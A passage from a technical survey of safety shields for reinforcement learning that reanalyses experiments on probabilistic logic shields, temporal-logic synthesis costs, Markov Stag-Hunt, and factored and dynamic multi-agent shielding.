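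The PLPG experiments used three games, each in two versions. In Stars, an agent collects stars on a 15×15 grid while avoiding fixed fires. In the second version, its moves are unreliable. In Pacman, one or two ghosts move around the grid. In Car Racing, a car has to stay off the grass on a smoother or a curlier track. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five runs per setting.

The comparison included unshielded PPO and a rejecting shield that used the same rules and sensors as PLPG. The table shows violations accumulated over training, scaled from 0 to 1 separately for each task. The noisy sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99 per cent. The rejecting shield had to round their readings to 0 or 1.

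| Task | PPO | Rejecting shield, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | Rejecting shield, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

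With perfect sensors, PLPG's normalised safety violation averages 0.34 across the six tasks, about 41 per cent lower than the rejecting shield's 0.58 and 57 per cent lower than PPO's 0.78. The paper's text gives smaller reductions, 25.7 and 50.2 per cent, which do not follow from these averages. Average normalised return was 0.64 for both PLPG and PPO and 0.60 for the rejecting shield, so the extra safety did not lower reward overall.

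Much of PLPG's lead over the rejecting shield comes from Car Racing. On the other four tasks, the lead is only about 15 per cent. The car's sensors detect nearby grass but not the car's speed, so an action that the rules allow can still carry the car off the track. With perfect sensors, the rejecting shield did worse on this task than no shield. This is evidence against strictly enforcing short-sighted rules, but not against the temporal-logic shields of the last section, which plan ahead. Yang and colleagues left out methods that need a full model of the environment because they had no such model.

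They also set α separately for each task, picking whichever of five values gave the fewest violations, the same measure they then reported. The plain rejecting shield had no comparable setting to tune. The choice of α had a large effect in the first Stars task with noisy sensors, where raising it from 1 to 5 cut the return from 0.74 to 0.17 and raised violations from 0.01 to 0.50.

### When the safety penalty has a gradient

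A penalty can only teach the agent something if a small change in the policy changes its size. Most policy networks produce a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For such a policy, the derivative of log P_π⁺(safe | s) with respect to the score of action a is

π⁺⁺(a) − π⁺(a),

where π⁺⁺ is the policy that results from applying the shield twice. For the robot at the pillar, a second application would raise the probability of going left from 0.66 to 0.90. The penalty therefore pushes the score for left up with a strength of 0.24 (times α) and the score for right down by the same amount.

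The penalty therefore has no gradient when applying the shield a second time would change nothing, which happens when all the actions that remain after the first application have the same rating. The Stag-Hunt shield for the mixed equilibrium meets this condition, so its penalty does not move the policy either. The same is true of any shield whose ratings are all 0 or 1, because policy safety is then exactly 1 and the penalty is 0 for any α.

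If only one action has a rating above zero, the policy also stops learning from the reward. The shielded policy plays that action with probability 1 whatever the scores are, so log π⁺ has no gradient. The agent behaves as the designer wanted, but its network has not learned that behavior and may do something else without the shield.

Yang and colleagues also trained agents with the reweighting but without the penalty. In Car Racing with perfect sensors, dropping the penalty raised violations from 0.21 to 0.58 on one track and from 0.17 to 0.32 on the other. This is hard to explain, because the printed rules for Car Racing contain no probabilities, so with perfect sensors every rating is 0 or 1 and the penalty should have had no effect. With only five runs, the differences may be due to chance. The software may also have applied the penalty to the base policy, as −log P_π(safe | s). The gradient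 of that penalty pushes each score by π⁺(a) − π(a), so it has an effect even when ratings are 0 and 1.

### Adding safety to Q-learning

Q-learning has no policy gradient to pass through a shield, so Chatterji and Acar rely on the penalty alone. Their method, probabilistic logic temporal-difference learning, minimises the average of

(r + γX − Q(s, a))² − α · log P_π⁺(safe | s)

over recorded steps. Here r is the reward, γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards, and X is the estimated value of the next state. In the off-policy version, X is the highest Q-value available there. In the on-policy version, it is the Q-value of the action the agent actually took next. The squared term is the usual Q-learning error. When the penalty has a gradient, it pulls the Q-values away from the best estimate of future reward and towards a ranking that favours safer actions, so the result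 is a compromise between the two.

Whether the penalty has a gradient also depends on how the agent turns Q-values into actions. A softmax policy changes smoothly with the Q-values. An ε-greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q-value except for a small share of random moves, so a slight change in the Q-values that leaves their ranking the same also leaves the policy and the penalty the same. Chatterji and Acar use both kinds of policy and state that safety information reaches their Q-learners only through the penalty. With an ε-greedy policy, the loss as printed gives the network no safety signal, so the shield can affect learning only by changing which actions the agent tries. In their single-agent test, balancing a pole on a cart, the shield made little difference to the Q-learners' safety.

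The method provably converges to the best safe policy if the agent has perfect safety information in every state. The proof assumes rules without probabilities and sensor readings of exactly 0 or 1. All ratings are then 0 or 1, the penalty disappears, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning restricted to safe actions, which has long been known to converge. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the penalty affects learning. Yang and colleagues' convergence result for PLPG depends on the same assumption.

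The Q-learning proof also assumes a fixed Markov decision process, so it doesn't apply when several agents learn at once. Chatterji and Acar extend the convergence claim from tables of Q-values to linear approximations, citing an older analysis of temporal-difference learning. But that analysis is about estimating the value of a fixed policy, and Q-learning with linear approximation can diverge. For neural networks, they say convergence is an open question.

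### Safer by whose rules?

For several agents, Chatterji and Acar call one joint policy at least as safe as another if, in every reachable state, each agent's policy safety is at least as high, as calculated by that agent's own shield. The definition does not include the joint action, so its meaning for the group depends on how each agent's rules account for the other agents.

If the two robots at the doorway each enter with probability 0.5, they collide 25 per cent of the time. With a sensor that correctly estimates the other robot's chance of entering, each shield gives entering a rating of 0.5 and waiting a rating of 1. Each robot then enters with probability 1/3, and the collision rate falls to 11 per cent.

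A designer worried mainly about blocked corridors might write rules that rate entering at 0.9 and waiting at 0.6. Each robot would then enter with probability 0.6, and collisions would rise to 36 per cent. Yet the pair would be safer by the definition, because each robot's policy safety would rise from 0.75 to 0.78. A faulty sensor can likewise make a single agent less safe while its calculated policy safety rises, since both numbers in the inequality come from the program.

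A hard shield with a correct model would prevent every collision at the doorway. Its guarantee applies at each step, whatever the base policy. A ProbLog shield provides the same guarantee only when every rating is correct and either 0 or 1, and the policy gives some probability to a safe action. Even then, it accounts only for dangers within the time span its rules cover.

Strict guarantees are also possible when safety is defined in terms of probability. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) describes a method that adds information to the state and restricts the agent's actions so that the guarantee holds during both training and testing. The method requires the designer to know the safety-relevant dynamics of the environment, which ProbLog shields were designed not to require.

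## What do more expressive rules cost, and what do they gain?

One shield can be more demanding than another because its language allows more kinds of rule, because it contains more rules, or because its rules leave the agent fewer actions. Each of these can change without the others, and each affects cost and behaviour differently.

### Language, number of rules and tightness

The rule language determines which rules a designer can write. A list of forbidden actions for each state of the water tank can't express "keep the valve closed for three seconds", because that depends on the past, but safety LTL can. Safety LTL can't express that a sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, whereas ProbLog can do so in one line.

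The number of rules in a shield is a poor guide to how much it restricts the agent. The one-rule Stag-Hunt shield that forbids Hare leaves the agent a single action, while a shield with a hundred rules, one for each fire on a large map, might hardly affect the agent's route.

A shield is tighter when it leaves fewer actions available, and its tightness can change while the language and the rules stay the same. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package among buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5 per cent. Three shields use the same rule and the same 20-step horizon, but permit a risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent. With either of the looser shields, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With the tightest shield, it learned to fly around the buildings instead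 and ended with a lower reward.

### Five formalisms compared

The costs in this table are worst cases, and every guarantee assumes that the model or the rules are correct.

| Formalism | What it can express | One-off cost | Cost per step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-by-state mask | Which actions are open in each state | Writing an entry for every state | One lookup | Blocks the listed actions, with no planning ahead unless the author did it |
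| Safety LTL | Rules about what must never happen, including rules about the past and deadlines | Up to doubly exponential in the length of the rule; linear in the game graph once it exists | One lookup and an automaton update | The rule always holds |
| Full LTL | Also goals that must happen eventually or again and again | Doubly exponential in the length of the rule | One lookup and a memory update | The whole specification holds, but there may be no most permissive shield |
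| Probability threshold | A limit on the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps | Linear in states, actions and horizon | One lookup | Limits the risk of each action, not of a whole run |
| ProbLog | Uncertain facts and rules that connect them | Compilation, which is #P-hard | Linear in the size of the compiled circuit | No lower policy safety than the base policy at each step, by the program's own ratings |

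The rows overlap because a solved safety-LTL shield and a ProbLog shield with ratings of 0 and 1 are both masks. The safety-LTL mask covers states that include the automaton's memory as well as the environment. The formalisms differ mainly in how much work the designer has to do by hand rather than leave to the software.

### Why temporal rules can be expensive

Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of its graph, so it is slow when the rule's automaton makes the graph large.

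Two safety rules written in the same language can require very different amounts of memory. Suppose a robot must respond to every request within five steps, and one response settles all earlier requests. The automaton has to store only the age of the oldest open request, so six states are enough, besides the error state. If the robot must instead respond exactly five steps after each request, the automaton has to store which of the last five steps brought a request, so it needs 2⁵ = 32 states. With 20 steps instead of five, the first rule needs 21 states and the second needs 1,048,576.

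For full LTL, the worst case is much larger. Synthesis means computing a strategy that satisfies the rule whatever the environment does. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) gives the standard result that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. For a rule of length n, that time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6.

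Designers can avoid this by using a restricted part of the logic. One popular choice, GR(1), has an efficient synthesis algorithm with applications in robotics. It runs in time polynomial in the number of game states, though that number can still be exponential in the number of variables. According to *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications*, converting specifications between GR(1) and the paper's own safety language can also increase their size exponentially.

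It is unclear how much computation time a designer saves in the worst case by giving up "eventually" and using safety LTL. The best general algorithms for safety LTL still take doubly exponential time, while the proven lower bound is only singly exponential. *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL* (Arteche and Hermo, 2024) reports that two earlier attempts to close this gap reached opposite answers, and that both contained incorrect proofs. Arteche and Hermo had claimed that the answer was singly exponential in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021), which they later withdrew.

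How a language lets designers write a rule may matter as much as what the rule means. In *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) compared fragments of linear temporal logic (LTL) that can express the same properties and reported worst-case complexity ranging from singly to doubly exponential. It is still unknown exactly where safety LTL falls in that range.

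These results describe the hardest rules of a given length, which a designer may never write. In PAC-MAN, for instance, the difficulty came from the maze and the ghosts, not the rule.

When the rule is only to stay out of bad states, probability thresholds avoid the need to translate long temporal formulas. With a million states, five actions and a horizon of 20 steps, the shield requires calculating about 100 million values, each a short sum over possible next states. These shields usually need a finite horizon because, as the overview explains, an event with even a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually. Without a horizon, the method would become nearly as cautious as a safety game.

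### Why "eventually" is harder to shield

Full LTL can require a drone to reach its destination eventually, without a deadline. This causes a difficulty that more computing power wouldn't remove.

Suppose the drone can always hover. A shield that permits hovering at every step lets the drone hover forever, which breaks the rule. A shield that makes the drone move on after 100 steps of hovering satisfies the rule, but a limit of 101 steps also satisfies it and is more permissive. Any limit can be raised in this way, so there is no most permissive shield, and the designer has to choose a limit because the rule doesn't set one.

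According to the overview, a shield does not have to force the drone to move if the agent will eventually try every permitted action, as an ε-greedy learner will. The shield then only has to keep the drone out of states from which it cannot arrive, such as one with too little battery. Without that assumption, the shield has to force particular actions, and it may do so just before the agent would have met the goal unaided. One proposed remedy assigns separate penalties to violations and interventions and weighs them against each other.

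The simplest alternative is often a deadline, which turns the goal back into a safety rule. But counting a 30-minute deadline in seconds can multiply the number of game positions by about 1,800.

### Compiling a logic program into a circuit

The main computational problem for a ProbLog shield is summing over possible worlds, whose number doubles with each additional independent fact. Exact calculation is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and no known method does that efficiently for every formula.

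Knowledge compilation avoids repeating this work at every step. The software turns the program into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications with blanks for the probabilities. For the robot at the pillar, the circuit can be written as

P(safe) = π(left) · (1 − s_left) + π(right) · (1 − s_right),

where s_left and s_right are the sensor probabilities. This takes five arithmetic operations and avoids listing the program's eight possible worlds. At the next step the policy and the sensors supply new numbers, but the circuit stays the same. With ten directions and ten sensors, there would be 10,240 worlds, and the same kind of circuit would need 29 operations.

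*KLay* (2024), which describes a way to speed up such circuits, explains that compiling a formula into a suitable form is #P-hard, but calculating a probability afterwards takes time linear in the size of the circuit. For some programs, that circuit is enormous.

The robot's program is easy to compile because each danger has its own sensor. If several dangers depend on the same uncertain fact, such as whether the brakes are worn, the compiler can't treat them separately and has to work through both cases, worn and not worn. Each further shared fact can double the number of cases.

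Whether compilation is worthwhile depends on how often the agent uses the result. A ten-minute compilation would add only a millisecond per step over a training run of 600,000 steps, the length Yang and colleagues used. Changing the rules generally requires recompilation, but a new sensor reading does not.

Looking further ahead makes the program harder to compile. The driving rules of Ascari and colleagues use five actions and four sensors for the neighbouring cells. If those sensors were uncertain, one step would have 80 possible worlds, and three steps, each with its own action and readings, would have 512,000. Their safety critic avoids this growth by reusing the one-step rating the shield has already calculated, with no further logical inference.

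### Run times published so far

ProbLog normally compiles and evaluates its circuits on an ordinary processor. Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many identical calculations at once, and *KLay* notes that arithmetic circuits don't fit this pattern well. *XLOG* (2026) presents an engine that does both steps, compilation and evaluation, on the GPU. One pass through its circuit calculates an exact probability, and a backward pass gives the exact gradients needed for learning.

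The closest recent measurements come from a different problem, reasoning over ontologies, which are formal descriptions of categories and how they relate. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compiles ontologies into circuits. With fewer than 10,000 individuals in the data, both compilation and conventional search took less than a second. Run times grew exponentially for every method, but more slowly for circuits on a GPU, which were almost a thousand times faster than the alternatives. Similar gains are plausible for shields, especially when many simulated agents query the same circuit at once. But a shield's rules may be much smaller than an ontology, so there would be less time to save.

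There is little evidence on how much computation shields themselves require. Pranger and Könighofer say that calculating the risks can be intensive, but they give no run times. Chatterji and Acar compare a "weak" and a "strong" shield, also without run times, and suggest studying how a shield's complexity affects computational load and safety.

### Weak and strong rules in Markov Stag-Hunt

That comparison uses Markov Stag-Hunt, a version of Stag-Hunt in which two agents move around a 5×5 grid for 200 steps. The grid contains one stag and two plants, which stay in place until an agent reaches them. At each step, an agent moves one cell in any of four directions or stays put.

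An agent that reaches a plant earns 2. If both agents step onto the stag's cell at the same time, each earns 10, but an agent that gets there alone loses 2. The plant or stag then reappears elsewhere. Chatterji and Acar wrote their own version of the environment because the original code isn't public, and they warn against comparing results with the earlier work.

They trained independent PPO agents without a shield, with the weak shield and with the strong shield, using five random seeds for each. The table shows averages per episode ± standard deviations, which cover variation between episodes as well as between runs.

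| Measure | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stags caught | 0.09 ± 0.11 | 12.80 ± 7.41 | 77.32 ± 8.82 |
| Plants harvested | 18.74 ± 4.98 | 18.73 ± 4.26 | 11.33 ± 4.08 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.50 ± 2.04 | 14.25 ± 3.57 | 11.07 ± 3.25 |
| Return in training | 13.71 ± 4.97 | 68.48 ± 35.19 | 386.86 ± 46.50 |
| Return in evaluation | 16.07 ± 5.80 | 79.80 ± 38.33 | 393.07 ± 65.27 |
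| Mean safety | not reported | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |

The stag counts seem to include each agent's catch separately, so one joint catch counts as two. If so, the average return per agent should equal plants minus penalties plus five times the stag count. This gives exactly 68.48 for the weak shield, 386.86 for the strong one, and 13.69 without a shield. The strong-shield pairs therefore made about 39 joint catches per episode, and the weak-shield pairs about six.

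Agents with the strong shield clearly hunt much more and earn a much higher return. The safety scores are less informative because each shield is scored against its own rules. A score of 0.95 under strict rules doesn't mean less safety than 0.96 under loose ones.

### The strong shield is stricter, not richer

Both shields are ProbLog programs with the same inputs: the agent's policy, four sensors for the direction of the stag, and two for whether the stag is next to the agent and next to its partner. Both define "going towards the stag" in the same way. The strong shield has three rules about what is unsafe, and the weak shield has only the last of them:

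| Situation | Weak shield permits | Strong shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| The stag is not next to the agent | Any action | Only moves towards the stag |
| The stag is next to the agent but not its partner | Any action | Only waiting |
| The stag is next to both agents | Only moves towards the stag | Only moves towards the stag |

The weak shield has an additional line that makes every action safe when the stag isn't nearby. The other lines already imply this, so removing the line wouldn't change the behaviour the program permits.

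All six sensors read either 0 or 1, and neither program contains uncertain rules, so by Chatterji and Acar's lemma every safety rating is also 0 or 1. Neither shield uses ProbLog's ability to reason about probabilities, and a lookup table with at most 64 rows, one for each combination of sensor readings, could replace either of them. The comparison therefore changes both the number of rules and their tightness, but not the language.

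The strong shield is far more restrictive than the weak one. If "next to" means sharing a side and the agents stand on random cells other than the stag's, the weak shield restricts an agent in about 2 per cent of arrangements, while the strong shield restricts it in all of them. The strong shield leaves two of the five actions in two-thirds of arrangements and one in the rest. When two remain, one is horizontal and the other vertical, and both lie on a shortest path. The agent chooses the order of its steps, but the shield determines its destination, the length of its route and when it attacks.

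Even an untrained network would hunt successfully under these rules. After a joint catch, both agents stand on the same cell. If the stag is equally likely to reappear on any other cell, it is 3.3 steps away on average. The strong shield lets both agents approach only by shortest paths, so they arrive and attack together. Over 200 steps, they would make about 60 joint catches, whatever they have learned.

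The reported results are well below this, at about 39 joint catches. The 11 penalties are also unexpected, because the rules as read here never send an agent onto the stag alone. One possible explanation is that "next to" includes diagonal cells. If one agent is diagonal to the stag and the other shares a side with it, the third rule applies to both, but only the second agent can reach the stag in one move. That agent then attacks alone and incurs the penalty. The software may differ from the printed rules in some other way.

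The unshielded agents are also a weak baseline. An agent that kept walking straight to its own plant could harvest about 60 per episode and earn 120, again assuming random reappearance. The unshielded pair harvested fewer than 19 plants in total, and its 5.5 solo hunts are about what two agents moving at random would make. These agents had barely learned to reach a plant, let alone coordinate with a partner. Part of the strong shield's advantage therefore comes from better navigation, which has little to do with cooperation. Even the weak shield's return of 68 is well below the 120 that agents could earn by collecting plants.

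Chatterji and Acar conclude that well-designed stronger shields may improve coordination and long-term returns. The result for this pair of agents (they also test groups of up to five) supports a narrower claim, that strict rules help when the designer already knows a good strategy and can write it down. In the drone demonstration, the strictest shield lowered the reward because its rule forbade a shorter route that earned more. In Markov Stag-Hunt, the strict rules lead the agents directly to the largest reward on the grid.

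## How does the cost grow with the number of agents?

For one agent on a 5×5 grid with five possible actions, a shield has to check 25 × 5 = 125 state-action pairs. With two agents, any pair for the first can occur with any pair for the second, so there are 125² = 15,625 joint pairs. Three agents have about 2 million, four about 244 million and ten about 9 × 10²⁰. Including the automaton's memory multiplies these counts further.

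Faster hardware barely helps, because each extra agent multiplies the work by 125. A computer 100 times faster couldn't handle one more agent in the same time. The best current methods can handle billions of states, but seven agents on this small grid have about 6 billion joint positions.

A coarser abstraction also doesn't stop the number of states from growing exponentially with the number of agents. In the six-cell corridor that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use as an example, recording only the distance between two agents reduces 36 joint positions to 11 distances. But n agents have n − 1 distances to track, so the reduction is roughly equivalent to removing one agent.

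### Dividing the map among several shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on any of their grid maps. They instead used factored shields, each covering one block of the map and whichever agents are in it. The designer chooses the blocks, and a synthesis program solves a separate safety game for each block before training.

An agent can cross the border between two shields only if both accept the move. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the corridor and another covers cells 4 to 6. If an orange agent in cell 4 tries to move to cell 3, the second shield treats this as a request to leave and the first treats it as a request to join. If a blue agent is staying in cell 3, the first shield rejects the request and the orange agent stays in cell 4.

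That refusal could cause a collision if the second shield had already let another agent into cell 4. To prevent this, each shield assumes that any request to leave may fail. A green agent in cell 5 therefore can't enter cell 4 until the orange agent has gone. A central shield would let both agents step left together, so the border delays the green agent by one step.

The safety argument has two cases. If no agent crosses a border, each shield keeps its own block safe, so the whole map is safe. If an agent tries to cross, it moves only if both shields approve. Otherwise it stays where it is, which both shields have allowed for.

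This works for collisions because they happen in one place. A rule such as "no more than three robots may move at once" concerns the whole map, so it can't be enforced using information from a single block. The argument also assumes a default action that is always available and safe, such as staying put for a robot on a grid. A car at speed can't stay put, so it would need a different default.

When a map is divided into blocks, each with its own shield, the number of joint positions the shields must cover grows exponentially with the number of agents allowed in a block at once, not with the size of the team. For example, four agents on a 9×9 map have 81⁴, or about 43 million, joint positions. If the map is divided into nine 3×3 blocks, each agent is either in one of a block's nine cells or outside it, which gives ten possibilities per agent. Shields that can each handle all four agents then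 cover 9 × 10⁴ = 90,000 joint positions in total. If each shield handles at most two agents, the total is only 9 × 10² = 900, and it would be the same for a team of a hundred. However, a third agent would have to wait outside any block that already held two.

### Collisions and rewards in the 2021 experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared the two designs on four grid maps with two agents each. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent learns independently except where it has detected conflicts with others. Agents lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and gained 100 for reaching the target. The factored shields used 3×3 blocks. The table shows averages over ten runs, from evaluation after 1,000 training episodes.

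| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield: steps, reward, collisions | Central shield: steps, reward | Factored shields: steps, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66, 89.53, 0.40 | 7.03, 93.85 | 7.31, 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96, 88.96, 0.20 | 12.08, 88.44 | 13.20, 84.88 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93, 30.38, 0.90 | 28.38, 73.94 | 29.96, 37.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97, 84.78, 0.30 | 11.97, 88.44 | 14.02, 83.77 |

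Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions between agents. Agents with factored shields took between 4 and 17 per cent more steps than agents with a central shield, which fits the delay at borders. On the MIT map, they also earned about half the reward. The extra 1.6 steps can't explain a loss of 36 points. Wall collisions could, but the published averages don't report them separately. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the policies learned under the two designs as similar in quality, which is fair for the other three maps.

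A collision penalty needs no synthesis, so it avoids the problem of scale. The same researchers tried raising the penalty for independent Q-learners, but no setting guaranteed that collisions would stop. On two of the maps, a high penalty made the agents stop trying to reach their targets.

The factored shields also worked with four agents, where the central shield was infeasible. In two navigation tasks, agents moved in steps of 0.1 units under 5×5 shields. They learned with MADDPG, a deep-learning method with centralised training. Over 20,000 episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward despite a penalty for each collision.

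Every shield in these experiments took less than two minutes to compute on a desktop-class machine with 16 GB of memory. A 5×5 block with room for all four agents would have the 244 million joint pairs counted earlier, so either the shields handled fewer agents at a time or the synthesis program did not go through the pairs one by one.

### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders delay agents even when they could cross safely. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes these borders by attaching shields to agents instead of to regions of the map. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close enough to risk a collision, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action, then split again once the agents move apart. *Online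 Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) describes an earlier method in which agents also compute protection on board only when they need it, using information about the agents in their communication group.

At each step, the algorithm groups the agents by position. It keeps a group's shield if the members are the same and the shield has not expired, and otherwise computes a new one. It computes the new shield by solving the usual safety game with a counter that ends the game after k steps, so it can ignore every state that the group can't reach in that time. This also makes the method usable in unbounded environments, where computing factored shields for the whole space in advance is impossible.

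On an open grid, an agent can reach at most 2k² + 2k + 1 cells in k steps, which is 25 cells when k is 3. Twelve agents that are far apart need twelve small games with 300 positions in total. If they form six pairs, the total is 6 × 25² = 3,750. If all twelve meet, there is one game with up to 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, positions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes central shielding when everyone gathers in one place. The agents have to wait for this computation during the run, just when a collision is most likely.

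In tests on grid maps with four agents, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues then used two tasks with continuous movement, where agents have momentum and need time to brake. In Spread, agents cooperate to cover targets. In Adversary, most agents try to reach a target while misleading an opponent. The shields used the true rules of motion.

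The table shows test results for MADDPG with three safety methods: a collision penalty, a shield, and a control barrier function, which is a control engineering technique that corrects movements before they use up a safety margin. No collisions occurred in testing with the shield or the barrier function.

| Task | Agents | Collisions with penalty only | Reward with penalty only | Reward with dynamic shield | Reward with barrier function |
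|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | 1.3 | −84 | −77 | −75 |
| Spread | 8 | 10.0 | −119 | −112 | −118 |
| Spread | 12 | 38.2 | −141 | −129 | −138 |
| Adversary | 4 | 1.1 | −30 | −25 | −23 |
| Adversary | 8 | 6.8 | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| Adversary | 12 | 43.5 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

With only a penalty, collisions in Spread rose 29-fold between four and twelve agents, while the number of pairs that could collide rose only 11-fold, from 6 to 66, so crowding also made each pair collide more often. The reward gap between the shield and the barrier function also grows, which Xiao and colleagues take as evidence that their shield interferes less. However, the gap never exceeds 9 points, and the reported variation in Spread is about as large.

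Twelve agents is three times as many as in the 2021 experiments, but it is hard to tell how many more the method could handle. Xiao and colleagues describe the synthesis as real-time but say they have not analysed its time complexity, which depends heavily on the program that solves the games.

The safety proof shows that agents stay safe while a shield lasts, but not that a new shield will exist when the old one expires. Suppose a car needs five steps to stop and its shield checks only three steps ahead. The car can satisfy the shield until it is four steps from a wall, which is too late to brake. The proof needs the further condition that k is large enough for every safe k-step plan to end in a state from which the agents can remain safe.

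### What an approximate model does to the guarantee

All the shields so far need somebody to supply the rules of motion. In their last experiment, Xiao and colleagues replaced these rules with a learned world model, a small neural network that predicts an agent's next position from its position, velocity and action. They trained it on 300,000 roll-outs, or recorded trials, in which the agents acted at random. The shield needs the finished model, so the agents had no shield during these trials. Real robots could collide at this stage.

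With the learned model, the safety rate stayed above 90 per cent and fell by no more than 5 per cent when the number of agents rose from four to eight. For agents with only a penalty, it fell by 10 per cent in Spread and 20 per cent in Adversary. The safety rate appears to be the share of steps without a collision (the printed formula counts steps with a collision, but higher rates are better in the text). If so, a rate of 90 per cent means a collision in one step out of ten, whereas the earlier tests had no collisions.

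Xiao and colleagues also removed the brake action for this experiment, which may explain part of the loss, because agents that can't brake are harder to protect even with a perfect model. An experiment that changed only the model would show how much of the loss comes from prediction errors.

Such errors can build up because each prediction is the starting point for the next. If a model were right 99 per cent of the time at each step, with independent errors, a ten-step forecast would be right only about 90 per cent of the time. A longer look-ahead gives agents more time to brake but relies on less accurate predictions. The paper claims a formal guarantee "with high probability", but it derives no figure for that probability and leaves accumulated errors out of its analysis, though it acknowledges that they could weaken the guarantee.

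### Later measurements

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) compares central and separate shields in a simulation where a line of cars follows a leader that speeds up and slows down at random. Each car behind the leader must avoid hitting the car ahead and stay within 200 units of it.

With three cars, two of them agents under the shield's control, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. At a steady pace, it would have taken more than two weeks. They then reduced the maximum distance from 200 units to 50. Computing the central shield then took 78 minutes, about 1,560 times as long as the 3 seconds needed for a set of local shields.

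One local shield for the full 200 units took 6.5 seconds to build. Brorholt and colleagues could copy it to all nine followers in a line of ten cars because every car makes the same kind of observations and follows the same rule. They observed no violations in evaluation. In this case, the time needed to build the shield does not grow with the number of cars. A team of robots with different bodies or jobs would need a separate shield for each type.

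Some of the joint computation returns when agents rely on promises from one another. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) checks each contract, a tuple of one promise per agent, against the joint states of the environment and one automaton per agent. Even with two-state automata, ten agents multiply the number of joint states by 1,024. In the largest tests, the search considered up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390. This all happens before training, and the agents need no central controller afterwards.

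### Do probabilistic logic shields scale linearly?

Chatterji and Acar write that their method "scales only linearly with the number of agents". Each agent has its own ProbLog program, so ten agents require ten queries per step. If the programs stay the same size, running ten queries one after another takes ten times as long as running one, but it takes no longer than one if the agents run them in parallel.

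However, each program may grow as agents are added. A rule about keeping clear of other agents needs information about each of them. If each of the n programs has a separate sensor for every other agent, it has n − 1 sensors, and the total grows roughly with the square of n. If the rules combine those readings in complicated ways, the compiled circuits can grow much faster. Chatterji and Acar give no run times, so the claim of linear growth is based only on the design.

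They also compare their method's scaling to that of factored shields, but the two reduce computation in different ways. A factored shield still checks the joint action of all the agents in its block, while a ProbLog shield of this kind rates only its own agent's actions. A single program that rated the joint actions of five agents with five actions each would need 5⁵ = 3,125 ratings, whereas separate programs need 25 in total. The number of ratings can grow linearly because no program computes whether the joint action is safe.

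The difference between each agent's safety score and the safety of the whole team matters more as the team grows. Suppose each agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a step without causing an accident, and accidents are independent. Two agents will both succeed 98 per cent of the time, but twelve will all succeed only 89 per cent of the time, even though each agent's own safety score is still 0.99.

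Separate scores can give a joint guarantee with little computation, because the chance that at least one agent causes an accident can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, whether or not they are independent. For the twelve agents, that sum is 12 per cent, but for a hundred agents it is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The limit also holds only if each score correctly accounts for what the other agents will do, and those agents are still learning.

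### What each design saves and gives up

In this table, c is the number of cells on the map, b the number of actions and n the number of agents. The formulas give rough counts of joint states and actions, and leave out the automaton's memory.

| Design | What the cost depends on | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield | (c × b)ⁿ, once before training | Any but the smallest teams |
| Factored shields | For each block, about (cells × b)ᵐ, where m is the most agents it can hold | Time at borders, and rules that concern the whole map |
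| Dynamic shields | For each group of g agents, (reachable cells × b)ᵍ, recomputed during the run | Predictable computing time, and protection from dangers beyond the look-ahead |
| Local shields | One agent's observations and actions, once for each type of agent | Some teamwork that is safe only if the agents coordinate |
| Separate ProbLog shields | n queries per step, each linear in the size of its circuit | Any check that the joint action is safe |

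## What is lost when one central shield is split among the agents?
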